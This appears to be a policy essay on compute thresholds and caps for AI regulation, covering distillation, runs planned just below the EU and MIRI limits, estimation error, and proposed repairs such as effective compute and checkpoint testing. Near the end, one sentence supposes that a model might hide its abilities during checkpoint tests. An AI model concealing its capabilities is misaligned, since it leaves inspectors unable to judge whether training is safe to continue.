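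A regulator would also have to decide how much a model must learn from another before the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. Nearly every model trained on recent web pages has learned from some text by earlier models, and hardly anyone would want to count those models' compute. The teacher's compute should clearly count if the student learned everything from it, but the answer is less clear if the teacher supplied only 5% of the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that Chinese developers were combining synthetic data with data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. When these methods are combined, it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the teacher.

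When training compute is used as a trigger, it is better to require developers to name their teacher models and describe how they used them than to add the teachers' training compute to the total. A regulator could then test student models that had strong teachers and used more than some minimum amount of compute in their own training. New York's original clause had such a minimum, which was worth keeping. Developers who secretly distilled someone else's model would have reason to lie, but regulators could still test their models after release.

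### Old models as teachers under a cap

A cap on new training runs would leave many older models available as teachers if they stayed in use, as they would under MIRI's draft agreement. At the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a student with 30 billion parameters could train on about 5.6 trillion tokens. The teacher in the example could generate all of those tokens, even though its own training used 500 times as much compute as the cap allows.

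Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text would make the limit tighter. Each token would take 2 × 10^11 operations to generate and 1.8 × 10^11 to train on, so the same cap would allow only 2.6 trillion tokens, or about 460 billion if nine in ten samples were discarded. But the draft's definition of a training run seems to cover only computation that updates parameters, which generating text doesn't do.

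Counting the teacher's training would be much stricter, because it would forbid any student of a model above the cap, no matter how small or harmless the student is. Aguirre's cap counts the teacher's training, but it is a thousand times higher, so the student in the example, with a total of just over 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be legal.

A ban on learning from old models would be hard to enforce. Text written by a model can look like any other text, so inspectors reading a developer's training data might not be able to identify it. The Commission exempted public synthetic data because of the same difficulty. Companies could restrict access to models they run themselves. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but it also says that when it banned one account, a new one replaced it. Tom's Hardware reports that some developers buy records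 of other people's conversations with a model. And when a model's weights are public, anyone can run it privately.

Small amounts of text can also be useful, especially for fine-tuning. Generating 10 billion tokens with a teacher of 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do this in about four to fifteen days if the teacher fits in its memory and the cluster runs at 5–20% of peak speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning.

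Distillation alone may not push capabilities above the ceiling, because a student that only imitates its teacher shouldn't become much more capable than the teacher. If the old models are harmless, good copies should be mostly harmless too. The copies can still make enforcement harder, since they need fewer chips to run and, as Anthropic warns, may lack the original's safeguards against misuse.

Combining an old model with other methods poses a larger danger. Developers can train a student model on only the old model's best answers, use the old model to grade the student during reinforcement learning, and then use the improved student as the next teacher. In fields where checking an answer is easier than finding one, such as mathematics and programming, students might surpass the original teacher this way while every training run stays below the cap.

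MIRI's 10^24 FLOP cap already allows for some distillation, perhaps unintentionally. MIRI used DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as reference points, and if the US agencies are right, both had learned from American models. Their low training compute would then partly reflect the stronger teacher models available in 2024. Developers under the cap would have whatever teachers existed when the agreement took effect, and no public study seems to have measured how capable a 10^24 FLOP student could become with the best of them.

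## What happens to training runs planned just below a limit?

A developer that stops a training run just short of a legal threshold avoids the duties that apply above it and still gets almost the same model. Nobody has established whether developers do this, and public estimates of training compute are too rough to show it. Under a cap, most leading developers would probably train right up to the limit, since the rule allows it. The danger depends on how far the cap is below the compute needed to train the first dangerous model.

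### What a developer gives up by stopping short

The EU's systemic-risk duties all begin at 10^25 FLOP, but a model's ability rises slowly and fairly smoothly with compute. The Hoffmann scaling law, at 20 training tokens per parameter, predicts a loss of 1.8411 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 1.8435 for a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference is about 0.13%, roughly a fifth of the error Gadre and colleagues made when they predicted the loss of large runs from small ones.

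Test scores would barely change either. According to the regression by Mertens and colleagues, using 10% less compute lowers an exam score from 50% to about 49%. Better methods would make up for the missing 10% in five weeks if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, or in 17 days if they cut it tenfold a year.

The larger the run a developer would otherwise have chosen, the more it gives up by staying below the limit. The table shows the effect of cutting runs of various sizes back to 10^25 FLOP, based on the same scaling law and regression.

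| Run the developer would otherwise train (FLOP) | Increase in loss after cutting back | Exam score after cutting back, if the larger model would score 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.002 | 49% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 0.015 | 44% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.032 | 37% |
| 10^26 | 0.044 | 31% |

A company that wants a model of 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to shrink it tenfold to avoid some tests and paperwork. Developers whose runs would end slightly above the limit have the most reason to shrink them, especially if they have no other model above it. A company that already has such a model has set up much of the testing and security that the next one will need. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most relevant providers have signed the code of practice that explains how to meet these duties.

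EU law also makes its compute threshold a little flexible in both directions. When a developer argues that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the European Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds it, so the argument should be easier to make for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but this discourages developers from stopping just short of it only if they expect the Commission to use that power.

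### How errors and later changes blur the line

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of it. The true figure behind an estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 could therefore be anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25. Conversely, a developer that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 would have to notify the Commission even if the model really took 7.7 × 10^24. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures, although the estimate may be off by 30%.

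Developers have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and the margin doesn't entitle them to report the lowest figure they can defend. But they may choose the method, so a developer whose honest estimates run from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 has a reason to prefer the low end. The Commission could remove that reason by comparing the top of the range with the threshold. With a 30% margin, developers would then have to notify it once their central estimate reached about 7.7 × 10^24.

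Developers must make their first estimate before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. A run planned at 9.5 × 10^24 exceeds the threshold if the developer extends it by just over 5%, perhaps because the model is still improving.

Later training by the same developer also counts toward the threshold. After pre-training with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer can use only 10^24 more before reaching it, or 11% of what it has already used. A developer that expects to update a model for years has to start well below the threshold to stay under it. If an update takes the model over the threshold after release, the duties begin when people are already using a model that nobody had to assess for systemic risk. The total also excludes the compute used to train a teacher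 model, which makes it an even weaker indicator of the model's ability.

Under a cap, a 30% error in estimating a run's training compute would make little difference to the model's capability. It is equivalent to about three months of progress if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, and six weeks if it falls tenfold. The error could cause more trouble in enforcement, because a government that accuses a developer of breaking a ban has to show that the run's true compute exceeded the limit. Negotiators could require the top of the estimated range to stay below the cap. With a 30% margin, developers under MIRI's draft could then plan runs of at most 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

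### Do developers plan their runs around thresholds?

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, warned that thresholds could encourage developers to game them instead of addressing risks. Pistillo and colleagues expect that some companies might find creative ways of counting their compute. They also point out that developers can plan a model with the rules in mind, which they see as an advantage because developers can prepare security measures before training starts. These predictions about incentives don't show that anyone has changed the size of a training run.

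Epoch AI's list of large models can't show whether developers are keeping training runs just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because it collects models above the threshold. It has six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where one would expect a gap if developers were avoiding the threshold, but its data end around mid-2025, before the EU's duties applied.

Many of the compute estimates are too imprecise to show whether a model falls just below a limit. Epoch AI puts Qwen2.5-72B at 7.9 × 10^24, but its method of inferring compute from test scores gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI lists it at 10^25 because it did better than an earlier Inflection model trained with that amount. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated range runs from 1.1 × 10^25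 to 10^26, nearly the whole distance between the EU's threshold and California's threshold of 10^26. The listed estimates closest to 10^26 are 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the second speculative.

Notifications to the European Commission don't yet show outsiders whether developers are planning training runs just below the threshold. The Commission says that its AI Office has received information from providers and discussed compliance with them, but it doesn't give the number of notifications or the sizes of the models. Even a full set of notifications would leave out the most relevant models, because developers that stay below the threshold don't have to send one. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine providers that don't comply with its requests for information, so it could collect figures for models on both sides of the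 threshold.

A cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP could have causes other than the limit. A developer's budget can easily run out near a threshold. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), a post by a co-founder of Anthropic, converts the two thresholds into money. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a developer with $6 million to spend would stop at 8.6 × 10^24. Chip supply can have the same effect. A company with 2,048 H100s running at 40% of peak speed reaches 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a little over four months, so if it wants a new model about three times a year, its models will fall just under the EU's threshold even if it never considers the law. A company may also move compute from pre-training to post-training, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5, which took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders who can estimate only pre-training compute will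 then see a smaller run.

Economists have a test for separating such causes from the effect of a rule. French labour law has long imposed extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and researchers found noticeably more firms just under that size than just over it, a pattern economists call bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the threshold, then check whether the actual counts are higher than the curve just below the threshold and lower just above it.

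A researcher could use the distribution of training compute to test whether developers keep runs below a limit because of the law. A tight budget or a chip shortage should shift the whole distribution, while a response to the EU's AI Act should produce a cluster of runs just below the threshold and a gap just above it. This pattern should also have appeared only after the law was agreed, and mainly among companies that sell in the EU. The most convincing test would come if the European Commission raised the threshold, because the cluster should then move to the new one.

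If reported figures bunch just below a limit, developers might have trained smaller models, or they might have trained the models they had planned and chosen lower estimates within the permitted 30% margin. Telling these apart would require an audit of the training logs.

There are also few models to count. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If models just below 10^25 were equally common on a logarithmic scale, about eight would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 without any bunching. Chance alone would put 16 or more in that range less than 1% of the time. For the end of 2026, the expected number is only five. Both figures include models released before the duties began, so the usable sample is smaller. Researchers would also need to know each model's compute to within about 10%.

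### Is a run just below a cap a failure?

A cap is supposed to make developers stop below it. If a company that would have used 10^26 FLOP trains with 9.9 × 10^23 under MIRI's draft, it has complied and the rule has worked as written. Training runs planned just below a limit are a problem when the limit is a trigger for oversight, because the regulator then misses some models.

Whether such a run also fulfils the purpose of the cap depends on what the cap is for. MIRI says that people who worry about job losses, for example, might want a cap so low that no new model ever surpasses the ones that existed before the agreement. A run below the cap that produced a better model would defeat that purpose. MIRI itself mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it hopes that the dangerous level is some way above the best existing models. If so, a somewhat better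 model trained just under the cap would use up part of the safety margin without defeating the agreement.

The margin between a cap and the dangerous level of compute has to cover much more than counting errors. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP before any post-training, using the methods available when negotiators choose the cap. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer because post-training can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, which would lower the dangerous level to between 3.3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Dividing by 1.3 for measurement error, and by nine for two years of threefold annual progress, leaves 2.8 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^24. MIRI's cap of 10^24 falls inside that range. Some of the annual progress may come from post-training, in which case this calculation counts it twice, but measurement error is still the smallest of the three corrections.

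The margin matters more if many developers train just below the limit, because they would all be trying to get the most out of the same amount of compute. If 50 models used exactly the permitted compute and their efficiency followed a bell curve with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found, the best would typically match an average model trained with about 26 times as much compute. The real figure is probably lower, because part of the measured spread comes from poorly recorded compute. Still, negotiators who base a cap on how capable typical models are at that level of compute will underestimate the best ones.

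If a cap is set right at the ceiling, a run that fully complies with the cap can still exceed the ceiling. With a margin between the two that covers all of these factors, it doesn't matter whether a developer stops at 90% or 99% of the cap.

### Several smaller steps

Regulators can reduce the incentive to train just below a limit by increasing duties in several small steps instead of one large one. Pistillo and colleagues describe two such proposals. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 draft from the Center for AI Policy, would require registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more. A 2023 proposal from The Future Society, a policy group, has tiers starting at 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP and a possible ban above 10^26.

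MIRI's draft also has tiers. A developer training with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP needs prior approval and must accept monitoring, so stopping just short of the cap doesn't spare it scrutiny. It could avoid monitoring by staying under 10^22 FLOP, but it would give up 99% of the compute it could lawfully use. By the same regression as before, that would lower an exam score of 50% to about 17%. Wide spacing between tiers therefore discourages developers from dropping to a lower one, although a developer that wanted only slightly more than 10^22 FLOP would still have a reason to stay below that threshold.

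If the EU introduced a light reporting duty starting at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would learn about models near the threshold, including those that might exceed it once errors are taken into account. Developers might then keep training runs just below the reporting level instead, but they would gain less by doing so because reporting a figure takes far less work than assessing systemic risk.

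Adding a second measure can make a law easier or harder to avoid, depending on how the law combines the two. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. At about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could have used roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied, and more as chips got cheaper. A developer would have to stay below both limits to avoid a law that covers models exceeding either one. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules that companies and jurisdictions can apply consistently, which would leave developers less freedom to choose a favourable way of counting compute.

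Tiers of oversight below a cap can give inspectors experience with runs near the limit and a chance to lower it if the resulting models turn out more capable than expected. They can't make the limit itself gradual, because training above it is forbidden however closely inspectors watch.

### Sixteen chips and 730 days

MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 H100s, the largest cluster its draft leaves unmonitored, to reach 10^24 FLOP depends on how fast the chips really run. With the H100's peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the calculation is

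16 × (989 × 10^12) × 86,400 × 730 ≈ 10^24

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The figure holds only if every chip runs at its full theoretical speed for two years. At 40% of that speed, a more realistic rate, the run takes five years, and at 30% it takes almost seven. In 8-bit arithmetic, the run takes two and a half years at 40%.

MIRI's figure is cautious for 16-bit training and plausible for 8-bit training, but few developers would plan even a two-year run. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a developer who waited nearly five years before starting could match the five-year run in about a week. A research ban would remove much of the advantage of waiting, but a developer who began the long run would still have to wait years for a result.

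## Is a measure good enough to trigger scrutiny also good enough to serve as a ceiling?

Training compute is accurate enough for regulators to choose which models to examine, but not to decide which are safe to allow. People who defend it as a trigger accept that it is crude because regulators would test the selected models before imposing anything drastic, whereas a cap used alone includes no such test. MIRI tries to compensate by setting its cap very low and restricting research. Several changes would make the measure track ability better, but the most informative ones need results that nobody has before training starts.

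### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler ranked eleven measures that a regulator might use, including a model's size, number of users and results on capability tests. Training compute was the only one they rated as easy to measure, hard to evade, known before training and easy for outsiders to check. They rated its correlation with risk as only "medium", below that of test results, and they call the ranking a first pass.

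They conclude that a crude measure should lead only to duties that are fairly cheap and easy to lift. A developer above the threshold might have to protect its model against theft from the start, but could relax that protection if tests showed the model was harmless. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, although a large audience doesn't prove that a platform does harm.

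Pistillo and colleagues also want compute to be a filter "rather than an end in and of itself". They argue that regulators shouldn't start with capability tests, because tests can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Tests are also expensive and unstandardised, and a developer can't know before training whether a law that depends on the results will cover its model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand thousands of tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

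One weakness of this defence is that existing rules rely on developers' own reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Outsiders could check compute figures in principle, but no jurisdiction the paper examined has an independent technical way to do so.

Testing models above a compute threshold can clear the harmless ones, but it misses dangerous models below the threshold. The threshold is still tolerable as a trigger for scrutiny because such misses are probably uncommon and usually leave time to react.

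### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) presents the fullest case against compute thresholds. Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm when she wrote it, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

She mainly argues that the relation between compute and ability changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These examples somewhat overstate the case against a FLOP limit because they compare model size rather than training compute, and developers often train small models on far more data.

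She also argues that nobody can predict at what scale a particular ability will appear, so nobody can justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. The evidence on individual benchmarks supports her.

Other objections concern what training compute leaves out. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. A developer can connect a model to a search system or give it whole books to read, which may add dangerous knowledge with almost no extra training. Smaller models already produce toxic text and leak private data they have memorised. Hooker thinks governments should say openly which future risks justify overlooking these present ones.

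She recommends defining more precisely how to count FLOP and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Each year, regulators would then examine the models that rank in the top 5–10% among similar models. The EU's poverty line is similarly relative, set at 60% of median income, so it moves as incomes rise. This approach would give regulators a steady supply of models to examine. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would rank that high, because the ranking depends on what other developers release and on test results that don't exist yet.

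Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes existing laws. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk and shouldn't determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. Problems such as biased hiring decisions or breaches of privacy need rules that apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a model. They still disagree with Hooker about how to choose which models to scrutinize in the first place. Heim and Koessler insist on a measure that is available early, which rules out an index based on test results.

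They have the better argument about triggers, since Hooker's index would require much of the testing that a trigger is supposed to avoid. But she was right to warn that capable models would fall below the threshold, as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B did in the EU.

### Why the defence doesn't carry over to a cap

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung write that compute thresholds shouldn't directly determine high-stakes decisions. Forbidding a training run is such a decision. Heim and Koessler write that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds so that they affect fewer models. They would allow fairly strict requirements based on compute alone if only a handful of rich companies had to meet them.

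MIRI instead attaches the strictest requirement, a ban, to a low compute threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, an amount many universities and medium-sized companies could afford. A cap at that level would restrict these institutions, which a high threshold for scrutiny does not affect.

A rough calculation shows why triggering scrutiny and setting a ceiling require such different compute thresholds. Suppose that a developer of typical efficiency would need 10^26 FLOP to train a dangerous model, and that efficiency follows a bell curve with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues measured between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The table shows how three possible limits would perform.

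| Limit (FLOP) | Chance that one run at the limit is dangerous | Chance that at least one of 50 such runs is | Share of runs at ten times the limit that would be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6% | 94% | 50% |
| 3 × 10^24 | 0.8% | 32% | 80% |
| 10^24 | 0.07% | 4% | 94% |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would work fairly well here as a trigger for scrutiny. A regulator would miss about one in eighteen of the models right at the line, and a smaller share of those further below it. The same threshold would almost certainly fail as a cap once 50 developers had trained up to it. Lowering the cap to 10^24 FLOP would reduce that risk to 4%, but 94% of the 10^25 FLOP runs it forbids would have been harmless.

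The figure of 10^26 is invented for the example, and the calculation treats developers as independent. The measured spread is probably too wide, so the real trade-off may be milder. However, the result for the lowest limit depends on the extreme end of the bell curve, where there is the least evidence. The table also holds only for one moment. If the compute needed fell tenfold in a year, a cap of 10^24 would perform as badly as the 10^25 cap does in the table.

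### MIRI's answer

MIRI cites Hooker's essay in its list of the weaknesses of FLOP limits and agrees that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Hooker concludes from this that exact thresholds lack scientific support, while MIRI concludes that the threshold should be low and accepts that the world would lose much of what larger models could offer.

Which conclusion is better depends on how much harm a single missed model could do. Forbidding about seventeen harmless runs for every dangerous one may be reasonable if one superintelligence could do irreversible harm on a global scale, but it is absurd if people could contain the damage. Hooker accepts precautionary rules in fields such as climate and public health, but only after governments have weighed the evidence. MIRI's evidence is that existing models trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP haven't been dangerous in the relevant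 sense, but MIRI still describes adopting its thresholds as "taking a gamble".

MIRI's other answer is to restrict research, and it expects compute to track ability better if methods stop improving. A successful freeze would keep the relation between compute and ability from changing each year, but it wouldn't remove the differences between developers. The draft allows methods that already existed, so weaker developers could adopt the best of them, which would make the average run at the cap more capable without any new methods.

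A cap can be combined with other controls. MIRI's draft includes inspections and pauses for monitored runs below the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using compute as the main trigger for a pause and recalibrating the threshold over time with test results. Recalibration gives a cap a partial second stage. It can correct the threshold before the next run, provided that models show warning signs while they are still safe, but it comes too late for a run that has already produced a dangerous model.

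Exemptions could reduce the opposite error, in which a cap blocks a safe model. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals that would ban training above a top threshold except at an international safety consortium, or where there is strong evidence that the model is safe. A developer would need that evidence before training, when nobody can yet test the model. If people could reliably predict a model's abilities in advance, they would have much less need for a compute cap.

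### Repairs to the measure

The main proposals for improving the measure differ in how much of their information is available before a run begins.

| Repair | Problem it addresses | What it needs | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Better methods and data | An agreed test and a reference model | Only as a forecast |
| More weight for post-training | Large gains from a little reinforcement learning | A weight that holds for different models | Yes, if the developer keeps to its plan |
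| Separate limits by domain | Dangerous specialised models that take little compute | Checks on training data | Yes |
| The developer's total spending | Compute moved between models or stages | Audited accounts | Yes, as a budget |
| Benchmark results | Models that are stronger or weaker than their compute suggests | Reliable tests of dangerous abilities | No |

A limit set in effective compute would count a training run with better methods as a larger run. To use one, regulators would have to choose a reference model and a way to compare performance. Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between loss, which is fairly hard to manipulate, and benchmarks, which are closer to real abilities but easier to game.

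In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered effective compute most suitable for use inside companies and recommended against using it in regulation. They cited the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and Google DeepMind published in 2024 as examples of where companies can use it to decide when to run safety checks. A company knows its own methods and can compare a new model with its earlier ones. If its estimate is somewhat wrong, it tests a little too early or too late. A government that used the same estimate for a cap might permit a dangerous training run or forbid a harmless one.

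A forecast could preserve some of the advance warning. A developer could train several small models with its new recipe, fit a scaling law and predict the loss of the full run. It could then work out how much compute the reference recipe would need to reach that loss. These loss forecasts are fairly accurate, but inspectors would need access to closely guarded recipes, and loss alone would not measure the effects of post-training or different training data.

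Pistillo and colleagues mention a simpler version that works like an inflation adjustment, with a limit such as 10^25 FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute". Developers would know the conversion rate in advance. However, a single rate for the whole field would ignore differences between developers, and unusually efficient developers are the most able to exceed the intended capability level while staying under the cap.

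If reasoning training adds far more ability per operation than pre-training, a regulator could multiply those operations by a weight before adding them to the total. Whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero would then exceed the EU's threshold depends on the weight and on the estimate of its reinforcement learning compute. With a weight of 90, the rough ratio implied by the first reasoning models, its total is between 4.8 and 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the reported chip-hours are right, which is below the threshold. With the same weight and Epoch AI's older estimate of its reinforcement learning compute, the total is 5.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold. With the older estimate and a weight of 10, it is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

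Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind's policy team think researchers understand too little about the different uses of compute, and how they interact, to build a robust measure of this kind. Heim and Koessler would avoid the problem by counting only pre-training and lowering the threshold by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements. In 2024 they doubted that post-training would let models skip several generations of growth in compute. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.5, apparently mostly from reasoning, would normally take about 28 times as much compute, which weakens that expectation. A tenfold buffer may therefore be too small even for a trigger.

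A cap could set separate limits for each domain, because specialised models can be dangerous with very little compute. When researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The revoked US executive order addressed such cases with a lower threshold for biological models.

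Hooker points out that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded this threshold about sixfold without being clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. She names Galactica-120B and a version of Llama trained on proteins, which can work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as biological models.

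Developers know their planned data and compute before training, so a domain limit still gives regulators early notice, but a useful number is hard to choose. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools use about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, that data quality matters much more for them, and that researchers know little about how they improve with scale. Regulators could still use a reporting duty to learn which tools exist, but a cap low enough to exclude the dangerous ones might also forbid a great deal of ordinary biology research.

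A regulator could look at a developer's total AI spending instead of one training run. The developer would then gain nothing by moving compute from a model to its teacher model, or from pre-training to reinforcement learning. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly for regulating companies, on the grounds that the frontier moves too fast for rules based on individual models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by contrast, finds generic thresholds for developers undesirable at present, and considers compute most useful as a first filter that regulators combine with other measures.

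Companies set budgets in advance, so regulators could use spending to help decide which companies must report their plans or admit auditors. But spending is a poor basis for a ceiling, because a large budget may pay for serving customers, and a small company can build on somebody else's expensive model. Unlike a FLOP limit, a spending limit would also loosen as chips become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling time of 2.1 years for computation per dollar. At that rate, a budget that buys 10^24 FLOP today would buy nearly four times as much in four years.

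Benchmark results add the most information about what a model can do, and Pimpale and colleagues found them a better basis for forecasts than compute. Tests can also give a model the tools and thinking time it has in use, which a count of training operations can't capture. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it surveyed bases duties on training compute, and that none attaches a duty to the computation a model uses when it runs.

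A law could cover models that exceed a compute threshold or match the test results of those that do. Transformer notes that some versions of SB 1047 did this and calls it "a bit of a fudge". When the threshold is a trigger for scrutiny, this lets regulators also scrutinize some capable models that fall below it, but only after someone has tested them.

Under a cap, tests after training would come too late, but inspectors could test checkpoints during the run. If they tested a run each time its compute doubled between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need about seven rounds. They would have to add post-training and tools before each test, because an unfinished model may seem weaker than it could easily become. The method would fail if an ability appeared suddenly between two tests, or if the developer or the model hid the model's abilities. Compute would still set an outer limit and the timetable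 for testing, but the test results would determine whether training could continue.
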